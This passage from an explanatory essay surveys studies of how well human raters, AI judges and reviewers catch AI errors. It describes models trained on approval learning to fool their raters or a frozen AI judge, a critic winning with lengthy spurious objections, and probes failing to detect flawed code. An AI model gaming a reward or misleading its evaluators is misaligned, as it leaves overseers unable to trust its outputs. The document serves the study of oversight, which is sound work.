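Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The rise in misses from 41.0% to 65.1% comes from the run with the task-specific reward, which they examined only in the code. They argue that its reward model also lacked the story, and that a model would have to fool its reward model before it learned to fool people. These are reasonable arguments, but they aren't measurements.

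The model gave more right answers in the corrected run, but no person judged the 28% that were still wrong, so it is unclear how many of those errors raters would catch. If they missed 70% of them, the same rate as in the original run, they would approve about 20 wrong answers per 100, compared with 35 when half of the answers were wrong. The model would be much more useful, but raters would be no better at detecting its errors.

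The faults in the training don't invalidate the measured misses. Human evaluators with the same instructions and time limits missed far more errors in one set of outputs than in the other. So the experiment still shows that the rate at which evaluators catch errors in one version of a model may not hold for the next. It provides much weaker evidence about whether ordinary, competently run RLHF makes errors harder to see, and by how much.

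Wen and colleagues' own control experiment supports this reading. When they trained models on the reference answers, so that only correct outputs earned a reward, correctness rose and misses increased much less than when the reward imitated human approval. Both teams' results therefore fit the view that convincing errors arise when wrong answers can earn the same reward as right ones. How often that happens in practice remains in dispute. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They doubt only that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much it happens when developers train on the verdicts of hired annotators.

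### The same decline in a newer model

A more recent experiment avoids the faults of the first but replaces the human raters with a language model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each question and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes became the reward. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to monitor the training.

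At first, accuracy rose along with the judge's approval, reaching about 73%. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less related to the truth, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the right answer. Missing information can't explain this, because the same model reached about 77% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers. An even weaker judge became unreliable sooner.

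The result makes the general worry more credible for current models, but it doesn't show that people would fail in the same way. The judge was frozen throughout, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. Human raters may come to recognise a trick after seeing it often enough, and developers can collect new ratings as the model changes. But people tire, and they can't vote eight times on each of thousands of solutions.

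Kenton and colleagues also tested a remedy called debate. The model being trained also acted as a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge saw the critic's objections before voting, and its verdicts stayed related to the truth for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, only about two points higher than without the critic, and mostly held. That stability matters more than the small gain when nobody has the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

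The critic also misled the judge until Kenton and colleagues limited its objections to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge too easily. Such a judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the model's accuracy rose, but its critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

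### Measuring again after training

A hit rate measures how well raters catch errors in a particular set of outputs, so a developer who retrains a model on approval needs to measure it again with new planted errors. Raters may still catch every error from last year's test, or every bug that a contractor inserts by hand, and miss the kind that survived training because nobody noticed it. The new model's own mistakes make a better test, but finding them requires slower and more expert checking than the raters can provide.

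Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier used to detect signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, on programs from the approval-trained model. It did little better than guessing. In earlier work, a similar probe had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, but those flaws came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to insert them.

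Spot checks by the developers may not help either, because developers can miss the same errors as the raters. In all these experiments, the researchers could see the decline only because they had reference answers independent of the approval they were training for. Once developers reward a model for matching a set of verdicts, they should expect a high approval rate whether or not the answers are right. They can check mathematics and programming against independent answers, but usually not summaries of long documents or open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues name both of these among the tasks for which developers most need a judge's approval as the reward.

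## Raters who see the AI's answer or advice first

One way to help people who can't judge an answer on their own is to give them an AI assistant, which may know things they don't. But raters then see its advice before they have made up their minds. If the advice contains the same mistakes as the output under review, raters who follow it will miss those mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that the output is right.

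### More help but fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which statements about a culture were true. For each question, three people answered unaided, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer.

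One kind of help, Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers randomised the order of the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from just picking its top choice. In the other kind, iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

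Shi and colleagues then divided the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own. Their q₀ is human accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which is the share of its errors that people would correct. Human accuracy on the questions it got right is q₁. The values of q₁ below follow from the other published figures.

| Accuracy of the human groups | Model wrong (q₀) | Model right (q₁) | All questions |
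|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, questions divided by Sonnet's answers | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, questions divided by Gemini's answers | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Sonnet alone gets 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Unaided groups had the right answer to 127 of those, while groups that saw Sonnet's candidates had the right answer to only about 71. On the questions Gemini gets wrong, the number fell from 132 to about 80. Overall accuracy doesn't show these losses, because it barely changed with Sonnet's help and rose slightly with Gemini's.

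Hiding the model's ranking didn't prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. Those questions have two possible answers, so guessing at random would have done much better. The rationales alone seem to have swayed raters. Gemini's subtasks left raters little to do. On the cultural questions, 96% of the subtasks were already answered when raters received them.

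One of the deception questions concerns a trading agent that buys shares after insider tips and then mentions the tips in a report to its manager. According to the reference answer, the report is not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's favoured candidate described the report as an attempt to obscure the reason for the trade. The three raters who saw this description all called the report deceptive, but they were less confident than the unaided raters, so they apparently followed the advice despite having doubts.

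Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They recruited for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a difference in ability can't easily explain the results, because weaker raters would do worse on all questions, whereas people with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right.

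Some of the advice was also worse than the model's own answers. On a set of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. Accuracy on those questions was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates than without them.

The researchers caught two errors in their own data that show how easily such comparisons can be distorted. Because of older records, the unaided condition had about seven answers per factual question, while the other conditions had about three. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so help looked harmful. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of formatting but only 0.08% of those given with Gemini's subtasks, which made the subtasks look more helpful than they were. The figures above come from the corrected data.

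### Fewer refusals of unsafe plans

The robot plans come closest to real oversight. Unaided groups refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans that spelled out objects and actions. Groups given Sonnet's candidates refused 81.2%, and those given Gemini's subtasks refused 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so the aided groups refused fewer plans of both kinds.

A fall in both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate suggests a higher criterion. Whether raters also became less sensitive depends on how far false alarms fell, which Shi and colleagues do not report. A rough estimate is possible from raters' overall accuracy on robot plans in the test set, which was 84.7% unaided, 82.6% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.1% with Gemini's subtasks. The table gives estimates for the case where half of those plans were unsafe and raters refused the unsafe ones at the rates above.

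| Robot plans | Unaided | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| False-alarm rate F (estimated) | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Criterion c | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

On this estimate, most of the fall in the hit rate comes from a change in the criterion. Sensitivity may also have fallen slightly, since false alarms would have had to drop from 20% to 11% for it to stay the same with Sonnet's help. If the estimate is right, an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt might catch most of the missed plans.

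However, only 11 people made the unaided judgements of robot plans, compared with 21 and 43 in the other conditions. A few unusually cautious people among the 11 could produce the same shift. The reference answers are also open to dispute. In one example Shi and colleagues mention, the reference answer says the robot should refuse a plan to slice a potato without guidance.

### Raters who know that the model is usually right

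Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, so few participants would know the answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the system chose the correct one three quarters of the time.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an OpenAI chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

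Each participant had exactly one question the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer to it, a hit rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies that participants rejected the model's right answers about 18% of the time, so d′ was about 0.6. When a participant agreed with the model, the chance that the model's answer was wrong fell only from 25% to about 20%.

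Twenty of those 72 successes involved no detection, because the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

Half of the participants had first read arguments by the model for both answers. During the experiment, they raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for those who hadn't read the arguments. They also did better on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. If it came entirely from the questions the model got wrong, their accuracy on those was about 16 points higher.

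That gain comes from an exploratory analysis. The planned test measured whether the arguments made people more selective, following the model less when it was wrong without following it less when it was right. It showed no reliable effect. The arguments clearly made people less deferential, but there is weaker evidence that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

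The second experiment gave raters far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

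Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. So did a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed a claim in the explanation. For example, a wrong answer about the law of evidence might state a rule correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looked up the rule would find it accurate and might never check how GPT-4 applied it.

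Alternatively, the web may have been misleading on exactly the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so that even an unbiased researcher would have become more confident in the wrong answer. The best way to find out would be to have many people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, recruited separately, who averaged 73%, about the same as the other participants.

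But these ten people's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points for people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The narrow spread in the main experiment suggests that seeing those answers lowered the best researchers' scores as well as raising the worst researchers' scores. The two high scores also show that good research could settle most of the questions, much as the skilled readers in an earlier section showed that AI articles contained usable cues.

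An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people factual questions from a test called MMLU and reading questions from QuALITY. People who chatted with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model, which seemed to explain their success.

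Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern for the factual questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Perhaps many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Someone who knows 30% of the answers, and otherwise follows a model that is right 70% of the time, will score 79% without finding a flaw in anything the model said. This advantage over the model alone will disappear once models know everything their raters know.

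The reanalysis is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people use. The number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy on the reading questions, so the success on those questions needs another explanation.

### Whether wrong answers look any different

Raters who can't check an answer's content may fall back on how it looks. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested how much they could learn from the look of answers by a small language model that Apple lets developers build into apps. They used 3,019 short answers that the model had given with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which 2,161 were wrong.

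Software trained on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, predicted whether an answer was correct only slightly better than chance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.55 with one method and 0.57 with another, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.2. Stated confidence did not help because the AI nearly always put it at around 99%.

Someone who had to judge these answers by appearance would therefore have had almost no sign that they were wrong. But the audit didn't test human raters, and its features didn't capture what the answers meant, so a reader who knew the subject could still have spotted many of the errors.

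Asking the same question again provides more evidence. When Pandey and colleagues collected five answers to each question and measured how well the answers agreed, the area under the curve rose to 0.75 for trivia and 0.79 for mathematical word problems. Withholding an answer when the five disagreed raised accuracy on factual questions from 43% to 83%, but left only 28% of the questions with an answer. The participants who caught OpenAI's chatbot contradicting itself used much the same method.

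Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Shi and colleagues found 39 unsafe robot plans that people correctly refused but Sonnet approved in all five of its answers.

### The same wrong score under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, kept the advice the same and changed only its apparent source. Education experts reviewed a piece of student work along with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient and was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece.

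The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's final mark and an objective rating of the work. When the score teachers were shown was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the score was labeled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

Goulas and colleagues randomly assigned the labels to identical work, so a missing or weaker cue can't explain the difference. Teachers either looked less carefully at a harsh score labelled as AI or wanted more evidence before overruling it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every score was wrong, so it can't measure how often teachers would change a correct score (the false-alarm rate). The AI label might also stop teachers from changing harsh scores that are correct, which would be an advantage in ordinary marking.

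Goulas and colleagues found that teachers credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when it was harsh, and that these beliefs statistically accounted for over half of the effect. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because the researchers randomised the labels but not the beliefs.

Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Being comfortable with technology evidently doesn't make people better at correcting its mistakes, although frequent chatbot users are unusually good at recognising AI text.

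### Disagreeing with a score and changing one's own

A rater can notice an error and still do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded both whether raters noticed errors and whether they acted on them. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 valid planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

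| | Expert disagreed with the AI's score | Expert revised their own score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 44% | 21% |
| Correct AI scores | 10% | 17% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.1 | 0.15 |

The experts' stated agreement with the AI gave some indication of whether it was right, but their revisions gave almost none. A company that kept only the final scores might conclude that the experts had barely noticed the planted errors.

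The lack of revisions may have been reasonable, since an expert who has already given the right score should keep it after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 of the 312 judgements. The lack of revisions would be a problem in a system where the AI's score stands unless somebody changes it, because an expert who disagreed without changing the score would leave the error in place. Designers of such tests should therefore count as a flag whichever response would stop the error in actual use.

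Larger errors were easier to notice. Experts disagreed with 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They disagreed with 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too severe. This difference fits the finding that the Greek teachers gave harsh AI scores too much credit, although it is based on just nine generous and 17 severe errors.

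The AI's genuine comments were sometimes useful. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, though one admitted not knowing enough to judge it, and the AI judge pointed out the mistake. After seeing the AI's unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores that the AI had not influenced, the gain was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the gain may also have come from scoring the same videos twice.

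### When following the AI is the better policy

Keeping advice from raters therefore has a drawback, and it can be entirely reasonable for them to follow it. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, anyone who copied Sonnet's answers would have scored 65.3%, higher than any of the human groups, with or without help.

The general argument is simple. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an AI system is right with probability a, a rater is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The share of disagreements in which the AI is right is:

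a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

This is more than half whenever a is greater than h. A rater who knows that the AI is more accurate, but cannot tell which disagreements are its mistakes, should accept the AI's answer every time.

People often defer to the AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person was right. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong.

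If rejecting the advice counts as a flag, H is 80%, F is 66% and d′ is about 0.4. These people ended up right in roughly 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, but they would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI.

That seems to contradict the finding that AI help made raters too deferential. The order may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues counted disagreements with a view that people already held, and people tend to defend a view once they have formed it. The experts who scored the teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores also changed few of their own. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, raters saw the candidate answers before they had given one of their own. The tasks and the people differed too, so this comparison can't establish that order is the cause.

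A rater who always follows the AI is useless as a check. Such a rater accepts every answer, so H and F are both zero and the likelihood ratio of a pass is exactly 1. As with developers' approval rates, a high rate of agreement can't show whether raters are still judging the answers.

Berger and colleagues propose a way to use the AI's accuracy while keeping human judgements independent. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

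On the averages above, the second person settled about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, no better than always following the AI. The advantage for oversight is that the first person's judgement still provides information about the AI's errors, except where people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

The better policy depends on what the rater is for. A clinic that wants the most accurate diagnoses may do well to have its less experienced staff defer to an accurate AI. A developer who wants to know how often a model is wrong needs judgements that the model hasn't influenced, even if they are less accurate on average. Uninfluenced judgements are also better when a few errors matter far more than the rest. A rater who defers to a model that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but will approve the 1% of answers that are wrong, even if they do serious harm.

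Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the help more appropriately when it included search results and other evidence but not the model's conclusion.

Hiding the AI's conclusion may not be enough if raters can guess it. Recchia and colleagues describe an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, has usually found it right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. They recommend testing oversight methods on raters who start with such a bias, since a method that works only for neutral judges may fail in these cases.

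## Rechecking code and papers that people had passed

One way to find out what raters missed is to have a stronger detector recheck the work they passed. The detector may be a better-informed person, an AI model or a program that verifies every step. If it finds real flaws, the raters' pass was poor evidence of quality. If it finds none, the conclusion depends on how good the detector is at catching flaws.

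Somebody also has to confirm what the second detector flags, because the first check has removed some of the flaws and left most of the sound work. Ben, the imaginary rater with a hit rate of 15%, passed 940 of his 1,000 outputs, and 85 of those were flawed. If the much more sensitive Anna rechecks those 940, she catches 68 of the 85 flaws but also flags about 86 of the 855 sound outputs, so more than half of her 154 flags are wrong. Anyone who counted her flags without confirming them would conclude that Ben had missed 154 flaws instead of 85.

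### Bugs that contractors planted in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of this method at OpenAI. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to read an answer and comment on its faults. The model is long out of date, but the study's findings about human reviewers don't depend on the model being current.

The researchers wanted bugs whose location they knew, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce that rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, then reviewed the altered code. They had a median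 of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The choice of bugs should, if anything, have favoured people, because the contractors looked for bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar bugs, but even without such training, ChatGPT did better than the contractors.

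The code therefore held evidence that most reviewers failed to report in 50 minutes. McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and gave three reasons. The most important was that contractors made fewer comments than the models. Contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. Too few comments and missing knowledge call for different remedies, as with the imaginary raters Carla and Ben. The result concerns the contractors OpenAI was using, and the researchers thought that some people could surely beat the models.

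The models had a higher hit rate than people, but they also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, so some of the models' advantage may have come from a lower criterion. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for each passage criticised. A bigger bonus produced longer critiques with more real problems and more spurious ones, so the settings trace out something like an ROC curve.

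Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft did better than any point on that curve. They caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, mainly because they deleted some of its comments. A change of criterion alone wouldn't do that, so the contractors must have added some ability to tell real bugs from imaginary ones. The test included no bug-free code, so everyone's absolute sensitivity remains unknown.

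### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely.

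The two percentages seem to describe different sets of answers, so the fourfold difference may not mean that the critiques made raters four times as good at finding flaws. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had complained about. If it complained about a quarter of all "flawless" answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, no more than a second person found alone. If it complained about all of them, the figure would be 24%. The reviewers had also read the complaint before judging, and some may have accepted it too readily, as raters did with Sonnet's candidate answers.

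Even so, the recheck found hundreds of errors that reviewers accepted as real. A rating of "flawless" often meant only that one person had found no errors, and OpenAI was using such ratings to teach its models what a good answer looks like.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their referees in much the same way. In a 1998 trial, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, 221 of whom responded. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a later trial that randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. These reviewers received three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors.

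| Test paper | Serious errors planted | Found by a typical reviewer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 trial | 8 | 2 (median) | 25% |
| 2008 trial, first paper | 9 | 2.58 (mean) | 29% |
| 2008 trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 (mean) | 30% |
| 2008 trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 (mean) | 33% |

Nobody in the 1998 trial found more than five errors, and 16% found none. *Keep calm and carry on* reports 418 to 522 reviewers for each of the later papers, so chance has little effect on the averages. Training made only a small difference. The reviewers didn't rush, either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent an average of 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without.

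But these numbers count errors that reviewers reported, which may be fewer than they saw. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, received the paper with eight errors. She later wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wished, but they never asked. Her review would have kept the paper out of the journal, but it was credited with at most three of the eight errors.

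An editor deciding whether to publish may need only one fatal flaw, and by that standard the reviewers did fairly well, since 84% of them in 1998 found at least one planted error. If every reviewer had had a 25% chance of reporting each error, independently of the others, about 10% would have reported none. In fact 16% reported none, which suggests that reviewers differed in skill, effort or how soon they stopped. Authors correcting a paper and readers relying on it need to know about all the errors, and for them a hit rate of about 30% is low.

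Neither trial shows how often reviewers object to things that aren't wrong.

### AI checkers on papers that referees accepted

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, gave AI systems a similar test, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. These results aren't directly comparable with the *BMJ* results, because the papers and errors were different, and Litvak had replaced an earlier set of errors that were too easy for the models.

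GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check, so a reader would have to sort through them without knowing how many were right.

Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No sentence in the altered paper was wrong, so only a reader who knew to expect that statement could notice it was missing.

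In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for existing errors by running a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 errors the researchers had planted, so it probably missed many real ones. Correcting the counts for false flags and missed errors can also give an estimate of how many errors remain.

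In one confirmed error, a paper described a data set as 100 times larger than it was. Most of the 263 confirmed errors were less serious. The researchers judged 86 of them substantive, meaning that the error could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. The researchers were checking flags from their own system, which could have made them lenient in confirming them.

Referees mainly judge whether a paper deserves publication, and few would check every formula to decide that. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the formulas are right, and referees who accept a paper with a wrong cross-reference haven't necessarily failed at their job.

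### AI and human referees on the same papers

Studies that compare whole reviews usually rely on expert judgments of the criticisms rather than on planted errors. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from AI models given the same unrevised manuscripts. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

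GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that referee, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers, because the instructions limited each AI review to five points, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A referee who lists every small concern will have a lower share of important ones.

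About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review, although most papers had about three human reviews. The scientists could confirm many of the AI criticisms, so the referees had left real problems unreported. But a panel of AI reviewers would bring less variety than its size suggests, because criticisms overlapped by 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and by only 3.1% between pairs of people. Kim and colleagues also identified 16 weaknesses specific to the AI reviewers. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect points came from not knowing a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material across long files or exaggerating minor issues.

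Newer models may do better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews of the same drafts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays academics well for detailed comments, and the drafts' authors rated most of them highly. Claude's reviews were better than the human ones on every criterion the researchers measured. They contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, and they cited no invented sources.

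GPT-5.5 did most of the judging, and AI models may prefer text written by other AI models. To test for this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample of the pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews, so a simple preference for AI prose is an unlikely explanation, although the editors saw only part of the material.

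The two studies disagree about whether AI or human reviews contain more incorrect claims. This may be because one study used a newer model, or because the fields, instructions or human reviewers differed. King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons that reached opposite results.

None of this measures what share of a paper's errors AI referees find. A review can make only correct and important criticisms and still miss the error that ruins the paper. To measure how often that happens, an editor needs to test AI referees on papers with known errors, which should include omissions.

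### When the planted flaw is not a flaw

Planting an error in a research design is harder than planting one in a formula, because everyone can agree that the altered formula is wrong. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs from prominent machine learning papers. One design in each pair described the real experiment, and the other included a deliberate flaw, such as more tuning for one method than for the method it was compared with. The median edit changed only 2% of the text.

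To check whether these were real flaws, the researchers recruited people with graduate training in machine learning. These validators first saw both designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and either chose the sounder one or said they couldn't tell. They then learned what the intended flaw was and judged whether it was real and serious enough to matter. These judgments indicate how far the reference answers can be trusted. The validators' earlier choices don't show how well people would find such flaws unaided, because the validators knew that one design in each pair had been tampered with.

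| Of three leading AI models, how many chose the original design in both orders | Pairs reviewed | Pairs with a valid flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 66% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 41 | 93% |

Ebadian and colleagues deliberately reviewed many hard pairs, so they weighted the results to match the whole collection and estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). In the pairs where all three models failed, however, validators rejected a third of the supposed flaws. They usually agreed that the edit had changed the method, but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. Someone who treated every label as true would blame the models for missing flaws that competent people don't recognise as flaws. The validators could be wrong too, since only one person reviewed each pair.

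The same problem affects any recheck in which a stronger detector disagrees with the original raters. The disagreements tend to include the hardest cases, where the reference answer is least reliable.

The models also did much worse without a second design for comparison. Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the two best, chose the original design roughly 87% of the time when it saw both together. When it scored each design separately, it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, its d′ fell from about 1.6 to 0.7. A referee normally sees one design, so the lower figure better indicates how such a model would perform as a referee.

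Models sometimes missed the flaw, but they often named the detail that Ebadian and colleagues had changed, then excused it as standard practice or praised the design for disclosing it. When the researchers told two models to look for a defect, both did better. The instruction helped only because the models could recognise some of the flaws they had passed. A count of final choices does not separate flaws the models missed from those they noticed but accepted.

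### A search for counterexamples

A mathematical theorem usually covers every case of some kind, so a single counterexample refutes it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports a large search for counterexamples. He and his colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, an online archive, and try to construct explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

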